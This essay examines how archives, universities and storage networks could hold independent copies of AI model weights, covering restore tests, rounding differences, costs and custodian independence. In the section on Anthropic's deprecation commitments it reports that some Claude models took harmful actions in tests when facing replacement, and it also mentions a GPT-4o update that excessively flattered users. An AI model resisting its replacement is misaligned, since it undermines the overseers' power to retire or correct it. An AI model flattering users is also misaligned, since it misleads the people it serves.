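# Independent custody of AI models: how archives, universities and storage networks could hold copies and check one another

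## Who holds copies of AI models today, and what could go wrong?

Under independent custody, several institutions outside the company that trained an AI model each hold a copy of the model, or a share of the key that decrypts a copy, and sign for what they received. These custodians might be archives, universities or storage networks. The purpose is to keep any developer from controlling the only usable copy, meaning one that its holder can decrypt, load and run without the developer's help.

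No group of independent custodians appears to hold copies of the leading closed models and check one another's. One large developer, Anthropic, has publicly promised to keep its own old models, and two researchers have proposed that third parties host retired ones. Custodians could check one another using methods that libraries, cryptographers and the software industry developed for other material.

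### What there is to keep

A language model such as ChatGPT or Claude works by doing arithmetic with a long list of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's software adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. The developer then stores them as ordinary files. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on one hard drive. The model cannot run without its weights, and training again by the same recipe would produce a similar but not identical model.

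Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone may then download, store and run these open-weight models. Other developers keep their weights private. A customer of one of these closed models sends text to the developer's servers through an API (a connection that lets one program call another) and gets text back, but never receives the weights.

Whether researchers can keep a copy of a model already affects how they work. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which presents two collections of machine-written English and Czech, prioritised sampling closed models while they were still available. It did not routinely sample open models, because those could be archived in full and used to generate the text later. However, *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* cautions that an exact rerun may also depend on other files, the inference software and the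 hardware.

People who store files commonly use hashes to check that the files haven't changed. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing a single weight in a model with 405 billion of them produces, in practice, a quite different result. Somebody who downloads an open model from a stranger's server can compute its hash and compare it with the one the developer published. If the two match, the file is the same as the developer's.

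A digital signature ties a statement to whoever made it. The signer uses a private key to produce the signature and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check it. Suppose a university library signs the sentence "we received the file with this hash on 3 March". If anyone later changes the date, the check will fail, and the library will have trouble denying that it made the statement. The signature doesn't prove that the statement is true or that the file is useful.

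Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. An archive without the key could store an encrypted model for decades without being able to run it. This helps keep a secret model secret, but if someone loses the only key, nobody can use that copy.

### Who has the files now

Anyone who downloaded an open-weight model has a copy, and the developer can't recall it. A closed model is held by its developer and any contractors that run it on the developer's behalf. Anthropic, for example, sells access to its Claude models directly and through Amazon and Google. On some of these platforms, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the partner operates the service and sets its own retirement dates, so a Claude model may remain in use on another company's servers after Anthropic retires it. A retirement schedule doesn't establish whether Amazon or Google could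 keep running a model if Anthropic objected or ceased to exist.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025) is the clearest public statement from a developer about keeping old weights. Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all publicly released models, and of all models deployed for "significant internal use moving forward". The commitment lasts for "at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". It does not cover models that Anthropic trains but neither releases nor uses much internally.

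Anthropic gave four reasons, each a cost of retiring models:

- Safety. In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Claude Opus 4, in fictional scenarios, strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, but misbehaved when the testers left it no such option.
- Users. Some people value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable.
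- Research. Scientists still have much to learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones.
- The welfare of the models themselves, which might have morally relevant preferences about being replaced. Anthropic called this the most speculative of the four.

Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retirement and to keep the transcript with the weights, but it did not promise to act on any preferences the model expressed. It described keeping the weights as a small and low-cost first step. It named no outside holder and gave outsiders no way to check that it has the files.

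People can support the policy without accepting the fourth reason. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator thezvi quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who dismissed the welfare argument as science fiction but said he was entirely in favour of archiving weights.

The first model to go through the full process was Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024 and retired on 5 January 2026, after about six months' notice. Retirement ordinarily means that the public loses access while the company keeps the weights internally, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes an exception: the company kept the model available to all paying subscribers of its chat service, and to API customers who ask. It also gave the model a newsletter, after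 the model had expressed a wish in its interview to go on sharing its "musings", and undertook to post weekly essays there for at least three months. Anthropic declined to promise the same for other models, and it still controls every part of the Opus 3 arrangement, including the continued access.

OpenAI has made no comparable commitment in its retirement policy. The nearest thing is a social media post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 May 2025, when GPT-4 left the ChatGPT menu. He wrote that OpenAI would "keep your weights on a special hard drive to give to some historians". TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4* reported the post. Unlike Anthropic, Altman had an outside recipient in mind, but his post is hardly a policy because it covered only one model, set no date and named no historian.

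OpenAI's formal policy is to give customers at least six months' notice before a generally available model shuts down, three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires something faster. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date, so the weights evidently survive in those cases. The policy does not specify what happens to the weights of other retired models.

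Google publishes its shutdown dates (the Gemini 2.0 Flash family was shut down on 1 June 2026), but we can't tell from them what happened to the files. When Anthropic made its promise in November 2025, thezvi wrote that it went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. This is the impression of one well-informed reader rather than the result of a survey.

Providers retire models quickly. Trackers cited in *When the Model Retires* (2026) put the typical life of a hosted model at 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24. The longest-lived recent models last somewhat longer. OpenAI set 11 December 2026 as the last day for GPT-5, about sixteen months after its release. Anthropic, which promises at least 60 days' notice, retired Claude Opus 4.1 exactly a year after the date in the model's identifier. From the retirement date, every request to the model fails.

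### Four ways to lose a model

Outside custody is supposed to guard against deletion, silent alteration, refusal of access, and loss when a company fails or changes hands. The evidence is much stronger for some of these risks than for others.

Deletion is the most obvious fear and the hardest to confirm. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* reports that the original GPT-3 of 2020 was no longer available to sample and concludes that it "is probably lost forever". That conclusion is a guess, because OpenAI stopped serving the model but may have kept the files. The version of GPT-3.5 behind the first ChatGPT, the leading example in vale.rocks' *AI Model History is Being Lost*, has also disappeared from public use but may still exist. An outsider gets the same error message whether the company moved the weights to offline storage or erased them.

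Some users now object to this uncertainty. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and brought it back after complaints. It then retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). Admirers of the model first asked for its return, and later asked OpenAI to publish the weights. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group asked OpenAI to promise publicly not to delete the weights if it would not publish them. ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续*, a Chinese account of the campaign from October 2026, reported no reply.

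There is better evidence of silent alteration, at least for the services that customers use. A provider can change the weights behind a model's name, or the hidden instructions and filters around them, while the customer sees only answers. Because language models also give varying answers to the same question, a customer who notices a difference can rarely be sure of the cause. One research group reports in *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* that, while revising a paper, it could no longer reproduce its own first results, "likely due to changes on the provider side".

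GPT-4o provides firmer evidence that developers change the model behind a name, sometimes before they tell anyone. In April 2025 OpenAI updated it under the same name, found that the new version flattered users excessively, and reversed the update within days. In September 2025 users who had selected GPT-4o noticed that a different model was answering some emotional or sensitive messages. According to ITHome, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT then explained the switch as a safety measure. The worry that someone could tamper with a stored model, so that a future historian would unknowingly study an altered one, is so far hypothetical.

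An outside copy would be more useful for checking the archived files than for checking the live service. A signed hash records which files the developer deposited on a given day, and anyone with access to those files can check them against it. A customer using an API can't compute the hash of weights on someone else's server. At most, a custodian could run the deposited copy for that customer and compare its answers with those of the service.

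Companies often refuse access to models, since they do so whenever they retire one. A government order can also cut off access. On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on two of Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and required the company to keep foreign nationals from using them, both in the United States and abroad. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably tell users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reports that Fable 5 returned to users globally from 1 July, after the Commerce Department lifted the controls, while Mythos 5 returned first to a set of American organisations.

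Nobody lost any files in that episode, but for nearly three weeks a single order to one company determined whether anyone, anywhere, could use either model. Outside copies would not necessarily have kept the models running. A custodian in the United States might well have faced the same order, and one elsewhere would have needed the means to run the models and the right to let people use them.

The fourth failure, loss through a company's collapse or sale, is the most speculative. Anthropic's promise to preserve weights lasts only as long as the company does. If a company is liquidated, its weights may be among the most valuable assets available to creditors or, if nobody wants an outdated model, only a storage expense. A buyer might not keep them, and it isn't obvious that a voluntary pledge would bind one. thezvi argues that Anthropic could practicably commit now to having others take over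 the weights if it collapses or is sold, and hold them until they are safe to release. He bases this on the gap in the promise, not on an actual case of a model being lost this way. His remedy is close to independent custody, except that outsiders would step in only at that point. Copies already held elsewhere would not depend on a failing company finding the time and staff to transfer them.

### A second copy leaves the first where it was

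Outside copies of a model prevent its developer from being the only holder, but they don't stop the developer from using its own copy, even if the model is dangerous or a court has ruled against the company. Discussions of custody tend to conflate these two aims.

Giving other institutions copies of a model would not limit what its developer can do with it, because copying a file leaves the original in place. If five universities received the weights of Claude Opus 3 tomorrow, Anthropic could still run the model, retrain it or sell access to it without their consent. It could also delete its own copy, and the universities' copies would then matter a great deal as replacements.

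Stopping a developer from using its own model requires control over the developer's machines, keys or staff. The export controls of June 2026 had that kind of effect through law, without involving a custodian. A scheme in which the developer gave up its own copy and could run the model only with the custodians' agreement would be different and much more demanding. Someone would have to make sure that the developer had not kept a spare copy.

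The aims can also conflict. Each extra copy makes loss less likely but gives thieves another target, and anyone who thinks a dangerous model's weights should be destroyed will see every custodian as an obstacle.

### The research case, and who would pay

Johnson and Obradovich (2024) argue for keeping retired models accessible in *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history*, a short article in Nature Communications. They accept that developers have a reasonable interest in restricting access to outdated models, but they also see value in preserving a record of the technology and letting scientists continue research across versions. They ask developers and policy makers to devise ways of retiring commercial models that balance these interests.

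*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examined 5,242 biomedical papers that applied one or more of the fifty most-used models. Of 8,931 pairings of a paper with a model, 77.7% involved a commercial closed model. In 42%, the model had already been retired when the paper was officially published, or was due to be retired within two years. The median gap between publication and retirement was 538 days, about a year and a half, which leaves other research groups little time to find funding and repeat the work. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that, of fifteen models named in one study, the provider had withdrawn ten by mid-August 2026, about two months after the measurements. Both papers count models whose providers stopped offering them as a service, but researchers could still run a withdrawn model elsewhere if it had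 open weights.

Johnson and Obradovich proposed several remedies, which vale.rocks describes and disputes. They argued that developers should face no penalties for keeping outdated models accessible. Developers could deploy an old model on request and charge users for access and monitoring, and the price would deter people with no serious purpose. They could also publish the weights. The proposal closest to independent custody is for a public body or other third party to host retired models from many developers and spread the cost across them.

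An essay on vale.rocks argues that these proposals are reasonable but won't happen, because developers have little to gain from keeping old models in circulation. Old models can embarrass their makers, because many have weak safeguards and some repeat copyrighted text. Their weights may also contain techniques that competitors could still use. The essay adds that paid access on request would favour people with money, and that a company could turn away a journalist who wanted to expose its faults. According to the essay, demand probably isn't high enough to pay for third-party hosting and probably never will be.

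The objection about demand seems right for a public service but much weaker for an archive that only stores the files. Serving a model means keeping expensive machines ready for requests that may seldom come, and keeping old software working alongside new. Anthropic says it retires models because this cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves. Storing the files is cheap by comparison, as Anthropic acknowledged when it made its promise. An archive could hold a retired model for years with no users, and find the computers to run it only when somebody had a question worth the expense. thezvi makes the related point that access would cost less if researchers accepted slower and less reliable service than paying customers expect.

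Developers have little incentive to give outsiders copies of their weights, even copies that nobody will ever run, because doing so puts their trade secrets at risk while most of the benefit goes to other people. Cheap storage doesn't change that. A developer would need either strong assurance that the custodians cannot read what they hold, or a law or contract that requires it to hand over the weights.

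## What must a custodian hold for its copy to be usable?

The weights alone don't give a custodian a usable copy. It also needs to know the model's architecture, how to turn text into numbers and back, and which software runs the model. Developers of open-weight models normally publish all this with the weights, but developers of closed models often keep it to themselves. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report declined to give details of the model's architecture, size or training method. William Kilbride, executive director of the Digital Preservation Coalition, quoted that refusal in a talk written the same month and doubted that archivists would have much luck asking how the system worked in order to preserve it.

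### The inventory

| Artefact | What goes wrong without it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nothing runs, and retraining produces a different model | Running the model |
| Architecture and configuration (the layers, their sizes and how they connect) | Nobody knows which arithmetic to do with the weights | Running the model |
| Tokenizer (the table that turns text into numbered pieces, or tokens, and back) | The model receives the wrong numbers and returns gibberish | Running the model |
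| Inference code and the software it depends on | Someone has to write new code and find out whether it is right | Running the model |
| Documentation, including the prompt format and sample answers | The model may run badly and nobody can tell | Running and checking the model |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) | The model answers, but in a different manner and under different rules | Reproducing the product |
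| Safety classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers) | Requests that the product would have blocked get through | Reproducing the product, or opening it to the public |
| Licences | The custodian may hold files that it has no right to run | Lawful use |
| Training checkpoints, data and code | Nobody can resume or repeat the training | Reproducing the training |

If a model's architecture description were missing, a skilled engineer could infer much of it from the names and shapes of the arrays in the weight files, though not every setting. A lost tokenizer would be harder to replace, because the weights don't record which number stands for which piece of text.

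A custodian needs more to continue training a model than to run it, as a small speech-recognition project shows. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) describes models for Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin, each stored as a single archive file that contains the weights, configuration and tokenizer. That file is enough to restore the model in a compatible version of NeMo, the project's software toolkit. To continue training, the team also needs checkpoints, which are snapshots of the training program's state. The team recorded checksums, decoding settings and test results, but keeps them in several private stores and logs rather than in a single public bundle. A custodian that received only the archive file could run the model but would struggle to check it.

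Training checkpoints for a large model take up a lot of space, partly because Adam, a common training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every weight. At four bytes each, these would add 8 TB to the checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights. Most reasons for keeping old models don't require the averages. Historians and safety researchers want to run the model as it was, and few will want to continue training it from where the developer stopped.

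Reproducing the product is harder to define, because a chat service may combine a model with a system prompt, several classifiers, a search engine and a memory of earlier conversations, any of which may change. Someone studying the model's internal workings can ignore these other parts, but someone who wants to know what a customer would have seen on a particular day needs dated copies of the system prompt and classifiers. Even then, they can't recover the search results. The deposit agreement should therefore state whether it covers reproducing the model alone or the whole product.

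### Lessons from particle physics

Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, have tried to make trained models usable by people who didn't build them. Experiments at its Large Hadron Collider use machine learning to sort particle collisions, and outside physicists want to rerun the analyses later to test new theories. *Les Houches guide to reusable ML models in LHC analyses* (Araz, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) reviews what happened when ATLAS, one of the experiments, published its models.

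In one case, ATLAS published the trained model with code that implemented the analysis, and with charts of the scores the model should produce. An outside team rebuilt the analysis and got results that agreed well with the originals. In another case, ATLAS published the weights and the Python code but didn't describe the inputs or outputs, or explain how to use the code.

The most instructive case was a search for new particles in which the network took 64 measured quantities and a score from a separate model that recognises the debris of bottom quarks. Outsiders had the network but couldn't reproduce the score. Five software projects implemented the analysis, and all found disagreements with the published figures, some of which arose before the network was used. The network's scores on a test sample also differed significantly from those of ATLAS and depended heavily on how people had approximated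 the missing score. The published file was intact, but it relied on a model that nobody had deposited. An AI assistant that relies on a separate classifier or retrieval system could fail in the same way.

Araz and colleagues recommend formats that many programs can read. They warn against Python's "pickle" files, which tie a model to specific software versions, and point out that even a minor update to a software framework can change how a model behaves. They ask for a plain file of sample inputs with the matching outputs, so that anyone can check a restored model. They also want archives to convert and retest their stored models periodically, since nobody can promise that a file saved in 2023 will give identical results in 2050. They prefer untidy documentation to none.

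These models are much smaller than a frontier language model, so the physicists' experience tells us little about the problems that size causes. But it shows that specialists with good reason to cooperate still leave things out. As recently as 2025, *Machine-learning preservation from ATLAS' view* (Murnane, Van Stroud and Procter) discussed how difficult it is to rerun such analyses years after publication.

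### The restore test

The surest way to find out what is missing from a deposit is to try to run the model without the developer's help. No developer appears to have let an outside custodian do this with a leading closed model. The following procedure is an inference from the physicists' advice and from the way organisations test their backups:

1. At deposit, the developer and the custodian agree on a fixed set of prompts and settings. They run the model and record its answers. The custodian chooses some of the prompts itself.
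2. The custodian's staff set up clean machines that have never held the developer's software, and disconnect them from the internet.
3. They decrypt the deposit, check the hashes and install everything from the deposited files, following only the deposited instructions.
4. They run the prompts and compare the results with the recorded ones.
5. They write down everything that they had to guess or ask about, and the developer adds it to the deposit.

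Disconnecting the machines matters because modern software often downloads missing parts unnoticed. A test on connected machines might pass this year because a library can still be downloaded, then fail in ten years when the library is gone. A 2024 talk published by the Digital Preservation Coalition gave the example of a Word document that depends on a font held by a remote service. Cloud software makes the problem worse because services depend on other services, and an archive has to map them all before it can be confident of preserving anything.

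The first test should take place soon after the deposit. The same talk describes minimal effort ingest, in which an archive takes the files in first and sorts out the descriptions later. This is sensible for a library with a backlog of documents but risky for a closed model, because only the developer's engineers can supply a missing setting, and they move to other projects or companies. Legal questions also get harder with time. Tonkin and Tourte (2024), in *Challenges in Data Preservation for AI and ML Systems*, warn that it may be extremely difficult to establish a dataset's regulatory and consent status after the fact.

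### Why identical weights can give different answers

The same weights can produce different text on different machines, which makes the results harder to compare. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order in which a machine adds them can change the total slightly. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16, a 16-bit number format common for language models. Adding them in a different order changes the last digit of the result.

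An accelerator (a chip, usually a GPU, that does this arithmetic very fast) splits each long sum into parts and computes them at the same time. The order in which it combines the parts can depend on the type and number of chips and on how many requests it is handling at once. *TOPLOC* (2025) adds the version of Nvidia's CUDA software to the list, along with small differences in how programmers implement the model's layers.

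The model gives every possible next token a probability. A tiny error usually doesn't change the text, because the most likely token stays the most likely. But *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that when the top two tokens are almost tied, an error can switch their order. The model then writes a different word, and everything after it may differ too.

Yuan and colleagues measured this effect by running four models of 7 or 8 billion weights on twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size, always choosing the most likely token. In BF16, one reasoning model's score on the AIME'24 competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve set-ups, and the length of its answers typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit arithmetic, both variations fell to zero. The effect was much smaller on a bigger set of maths problems, where the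 standard deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points. It was also smaller for models that don't write out long chains of reasoning.

So a restore test that required identical text would reject good copies. Comparing benchmark scores would be too crude, at least on a short benchmark. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) makes a finer comparison, using the probabilities the model gives each token instead of the text it writes.

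A custodian could set a tolerance for how far a restored model may differ from the original. At deposit, the developer and the custodian would record a set of reference answers and the probability the model gives each token in them. To test a restored copy, staff would feed it the reference answers and record the probability it gives each successive token. If the model wrote its own answers instead, one different word could change everything after it. At deposit, staff would also run the test on several kinds of hardware to learn how much difference is normal, and on a few models that should fail, such as the developer's previous release or a version compressed to lower precision.

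Suppose that the good copies differ from the reference by an average of 0.4 percentage points per token, and the compressed version by 2 points (these figures are invented). A limit of 1 point would then accept the good copies and reject the compressed one. The limit should apply to the average, not to each token, because a single token's probability can vary by more than 1 point even when the weights are the same. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the same weights gave the word "know" a probability of 49.75% in one run and 46.64% in another.

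If the test results for good and bad copies overlap, the custodian can use more prompts or do the arithmetic in 32-bit precision. LayerCast, a tool built by Yuan and colleagues, stores the weights in 16-bit form and calculates in 32-bit. New chips will bring rounding differences that nobody measured at deposit, so the custodian should compare test results from old and new machines while it still has both. If the hashes match but the test fails, the fault is probably in the software or hardware, because the weights haven't changed since deposit.

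### What it costs to keep, test and run a copy

A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 TB, and five copies take up 10 TB. (This size is an assumption, because developers of the leading closed models seldom publish theirs.) To run at normal speed, the model has to fit in the accelerators' own memory. The weights alone fill 25 accelerators of 80 GB, leaving no room for intermediate results. These chips commonly come in machines of eight, so a realistic minimum is four machines with 32 accelerators in total.

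The table uses prices of $23 per terabyte per month for standard cloud storage, $1 per terabyte per month for the slowest archive storage, and $3 an hour to rent an accelerator. These are round figures for planning, in line with list prices of recent years. A custodian would replace them with the prices it is quoted.

| Item | One custodian, per year | Five custodians, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Standard storage, 2 TB each | $552 | $2,760 |
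| Slow archive storage, 2 TB each | $24 | $120 |
| One restore test of 24 hours on 32 accelerators | $2,304 | $11,520 |
| Continuous service on 32 accelerators | about $841,000 | about $4.2 million |

One estimate, made in support of a proposal that developers should regularly prove they still hold their old models, puts storage at a few hundred dollars a year, or about $10,000 over thirty years with redundancy. At the rates above, thirty years of standard storage would cost $16,560 for one copy and $82,800 for five, while five copies in slow storage would cost $3,600. The estimate is about right for one copy, or for several that nobody needs quickly, but about eight times too low for five copies in standard storage. Any of these sums is trivial for a company that trains frontier models.

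But the estimate covers only storage, which is one of the smallest costs. An annual restore test would add about $69,000 per custodian over thirty years. Staff would cost even more. A tenth of the time of one employee paid $100,000 a year would cost $10,000 a year, enough to cover the whole thirty-year storage estimate. Custodians would also pay to move 2 TB out of cloud storage, and slow archive storage usually has a retrieval fee as well.

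A custodian could in principle do part of the test more cheaply, with a single accelerator. When the staff feed in reference answers instead of asking for new text, the machine can load one layer of the model, pass all the prompts through it, discard it and load the next, reading the 2 TB from disk only once. This would check the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer. It wouldn't show that the custodian could run the model at a useful speed, so an occasional full test would still be necessary.

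Running a model continuously costs about 1,500 times as much as keeping it in standard storage. This may explain why Anthropic promised to keep weights but, as thezvi notes, is only exploring ways to keep old models available once the cost and complexity come down. A custodian could reasonably promise storage and regular tests, and let whoever wants to use the model pay for the machines.

### Software ages faster than files

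Archivists have worried about preserving AI systems for some years, and they are pessimistic. Kilbride's 2023 talk starts from the Open Archival Information System, the main reference model for digital archives, which requires an archive to keep its material understandable to its users without the producer's help. He asks whether an archive could take in something as large and distributed as an AI system, let alone obtain the background information needed to use it independently. In his view, this would be possible only for a small, self-contained system with precise and stable requirements. Otherwise, people might one day ask a newer AI to answer "in the style of GPT-4", which he thinks would take us further from understanding the original.

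The 2024 talk adds that AI systems keep learning from their own outputs, so they have "no steady state" to preserve. This may be true of a live service, which its owner keeps changing, but the weights of a deposited language model change only when someone trains it again. A deposit of frozen weights, with a fixed list of other files and a written test, is much closer to the self-contained system that Kilbride thought an archive could manage, although it isn't small. His objection is stronger against attempts to preserve the whole product.

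Old software is a harder problem. People often pack a program and the libraries it depends on into a container, a bundle that should run on any suitable machine. But the main processors in DeltaAI, a research computer at the University of Illinois, use the ARM design, whereas most servers have used x86. ACCESS, a programme that gives American researchers time on such machines, warns in its guide that programs and containers built for x86 will not run on DeltaAI, including programs built on Delta, an older related computer. Even with an intact x86 container, a custodian using DeltaAI would have to rebuild the software, and could do so only if the deposit included the source code.

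Archives usually deal with obsolescence by emulating the old computer on a new one or by converting the material to work with current software. *Preserving Secondary Knowledge* points out that emulation in particular requires future users to know how to operate software from before their time. Emulation would also be very slow for a model that needs dozens of accelerators. Conversion looks more promising for language models, because the weights are plain numbers and the arithmetic can be written down briefly. A custodian could ask for a simple reference program that runs slowly but relies on almost nothing else. Future engineers could rewrite it for their own machines and use the restore test to check their work.

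All this requires people, and archives are short of them. According to the 2024 talk, time and money are the biggest obstacles to preserving digital material. The UK Web Archive grew from 365,000 collections in 2013 to almost 14 million in 2018 without a matching increase in funds. Tonkin and Tourte observe that outside a few very large organisations, most machine-learning data is in the care of curators, staff or students with few resources. If a scheme gave five archives a model each but no budget for testing, the files would probably go unopened for years.

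### Who could run a frontier-size model?

Most university research groups could not run the trillion-weight model in the example. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) put the practical limit for most academics at about 100 billion weights. Bau wrote that the hardware and engineering needed for larger models put research out of reach, even when the weights are free to download. A trillion-weight model requires several terabytes of accelerator memory, spread over many machines with fast connections between them.

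Bau's memo describes a public facility designed to solve this problem, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). The US National Science Foundation funds it, and Northeastern University developed it with the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which runs DeltaAI. NDIF loads a large open model once and lets many researchers share it. They send small programs that read or change the model's internal calculations and get back the results without taking a copy of the weights. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service is now open and free for research.

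Some national research computers are big enough to run the model in the example. NCSA, the Illinois centre, lists 608 Nvidia superchips in DeltaAI, each with a 96 GB accelerator. The weights would fill 21 of these accelerators, and using 28, less than 5% of the machine, would leave some working room. Isambard-AI in Bristol and Alps in Lugano have more chips of the same family, so they would also be big enough. A university library could therefore act as custodian without owning any accelerators, provided it had a firm agreement for time on such a machine. It would need about a day for an annual test, but a permanent public service would compete with scientists for use of the machine.

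So far NDIF has hosted open models. Bau envisaged that other providers might later join the network and host closed ones, as disinterested third parties with technical safeguards against theft. One safeguard is to limit how fast data can leave. If the whole service could send out only one megabit per second, a thief would need all of its capacity for about six months to extract 2 TB, which would give the operator plenty of time to notice. No developer of a leading closed model appears to have taken up the idea.

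## What makes custodians operationally independent?

A university library that stores its copy with a cloud company and tests it on a national research computer depends on two other organisations. If four more custodians depend on the same two, a list of custodians would show five separate institutions, but one closed account could cut all of them off from their files.

Custodians are operationally independent when no single person, organisation, supplier, order or fault can disable or direct several of them at once. The danger is correlated failure, in which one cause destroys or corrupts several copies, or the loss of one copy leads to the loss of another. Baker, Shah and colleagues argued in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* (2005), with web archives and photo-sharing sites in mind, that extra copies add little safety unless they are independent of one another.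 Nobody appears to have examined a group of AI custodians in this way, so the test below is an inference from work on digital archives.

### A counting test

One way to assess the operational independence of custodians is to list every person, owner, funder, supplier, software flaw, court order or disaster that anyone can think of, then count how many custodians each one could disable and how many it could direct. The lower the highest counts are, the more independent the custodians are.

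Disabling a custodian means stopping it from doing its job. The custodian may lose its copy, or keep the copy but be unable to take in deposits, check files or hand anything over. Directing a custodian means making it do something, such as delete a file, sign a false statement or release a model to someone with no right to it. An owner or a court can often do both. A cloud company can disable a library that rents its servers, but would struggle to direct it if the library's staff keep their signing keys in their own building.

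The strict standard is that no count should exceed one. Few real groups would meet it, but a scheme can tolerate higher counts if it sets a quorum, the number of custodians who must act together for a step to take effect. Suppose that three of five custodians must agree before anyone releases a model. Anyone who can direct three of them can force a release, and anyone who can disable three can block one, because only two remain. In general, if the quorum is k out of n custodians, no single cause should be able to direct k of them or disable n − k + 1.

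Storage alone tolerates more failures, since one good copy is enough to restore the others. But the custodians have to know which copy is good. If they compare copies and trust the majority version, anything that alters most of the copies can lead them to accept a bad one.

### What custodians may have in common

Ownership seems easiest to check, although one company can own several storage businesses under different names, and one operator can pose as many on an open storage network. Administration is harder to see from outside. In *Requirements for Digital Preservation Systems* (2005), Rosenthal, Robertson and colleagues considered it unacceptable for one set of administrators to control every copy in an archive, because human error and insider abuse are common. They pointed to the system the British Library was then developing, in which different people would administer each copy and no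 single password would give access to all of them.

A cheaper precaution is to require two administrators to approve every dangerous action. Baker and colleagues thought this would probably be less effective, because two people with the same preconceptions are likely to make the same mistake in a crisis. Outsourcing adds a further problem. If three universities hire the same computing contractor, one of its employees may hold the passwords for all three, and the universities may not know that they share a contractor.

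Custodians are also less independent if they rely on the same source of money. In LOCKSS ("Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe"), a preservation system from Stanford, each library owned and paid for its own machine, so no single budget cut could remove the material from the whole system. The team that maintained the software was more vulnerable because it had depended on a single source of grants. In 2005 it was moving to funding from the participating libraries. Rosenthal and colleagues wrote that after this change, no single budget decision would affect more than a few percent of the team's income.

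The developer of an AI model is the obvious party to pay for its custody, but also the party from which custodians most need to be independent. If a small archive depends on an annual grant from the developer, the developer can disable it by not renewing the grant, and the archive's director will know that when the two disagree. A lump sum that the developer can't take back, or a common fund with many contributors, would largely remove this power. A small grant to a large library gives the developer less power. A custodian's financial independence can be judged by whether it could carry on for, say, two years if the payments stopped tomorrow.

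Two custodians may rent storage from the same cloud company, or from two companies that both rent from a third. Keeping the copies in different regions of one cloud protects against a fire but not a suspended account. Baker and colleagues describe a customer of Ofoto, a photo-storage service, who lost all her pictures because she hadn't bought anything within the required interval and the warnings went to an old email address. A library whose billing contact has retired could lose a model in a similar way.

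Custodians that run the same software are exposed to the same bugs and attackers. Rosenthal and colleagues warned that a worm (a program that spreads itself from machine to machine) can compromise almost every system with a given flaw in a very short time. Using different software costs more, because each institution has to train its own staff and can't get help from the others. Some dependencies are easy to overlook, such as a program that won't start until it contacts its maker's licence server. The restore test on disconnected machines would reveal many such dependencies, and Baker and colleagues recommend a similar check.

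In June 2026, export controls imposed through an order to one company made both Claude models unavailable everywhere for a time. Placing custodians in several countries limits what any one government can do to them, but only if their suppliers are also in several countries. An order from Washington might affect a British library that keeps its files on an American company's servers. Under controls like those of June, sending a copy to a foreign custodian might also be illegal, so copies need to be placed abroad before an emergency. Even then, a government may object.

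A backup site can be far enough away to survive a disaster but still too close for staff to reach it during the disruption. When the attacks of 11 September 2001 destroyed a data centre in New York, its work passed automatically to a backup site across the river, as planned. According to Baker and colleagues, chaos in the streets then kept the staff from reaching the backup site, which eventually could not continue unattended.

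The test should assess control of the decryption key separately, because it can make otherwise independent custodians dependent on one party. If five custodians hold encrypted copies and only the developer has the key, the developer can make all five copies unusable by refusing to decrypt them. If a single office keeps the only key to all the copies, a mistake there can have the same effect. Giving every custodian the key solves this problem, but a thief then needs to get it from only the least careful one.

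### The attack on the British Library

The law in the UK and Ireland requires publishers to give copies of their publications to six libraries. Each library receives its own copy of a printed book, but the six share access to electronic material. In October 2023 a cyber-attack on the British Library disrupted both the collection of electronic publications and access to them, according to the National Library of Scotland's *Legal deposit explained*. The disruption extended to Edinburgh and Glasgow, although the British Library is in England.

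In August 2026, almost three years after the attack, readers in Scotland could again use electronic material from before it, but access to later material was still disrupted. The libraries had kept collecting websites, but nobody could consult the web archive. The attack did not affect electronic maps, which have a separate portal. The National Library of Scotland also kept collecting e-books and journals from Scottish public bodies, charities and other non-commercial publishers, and making them available online.

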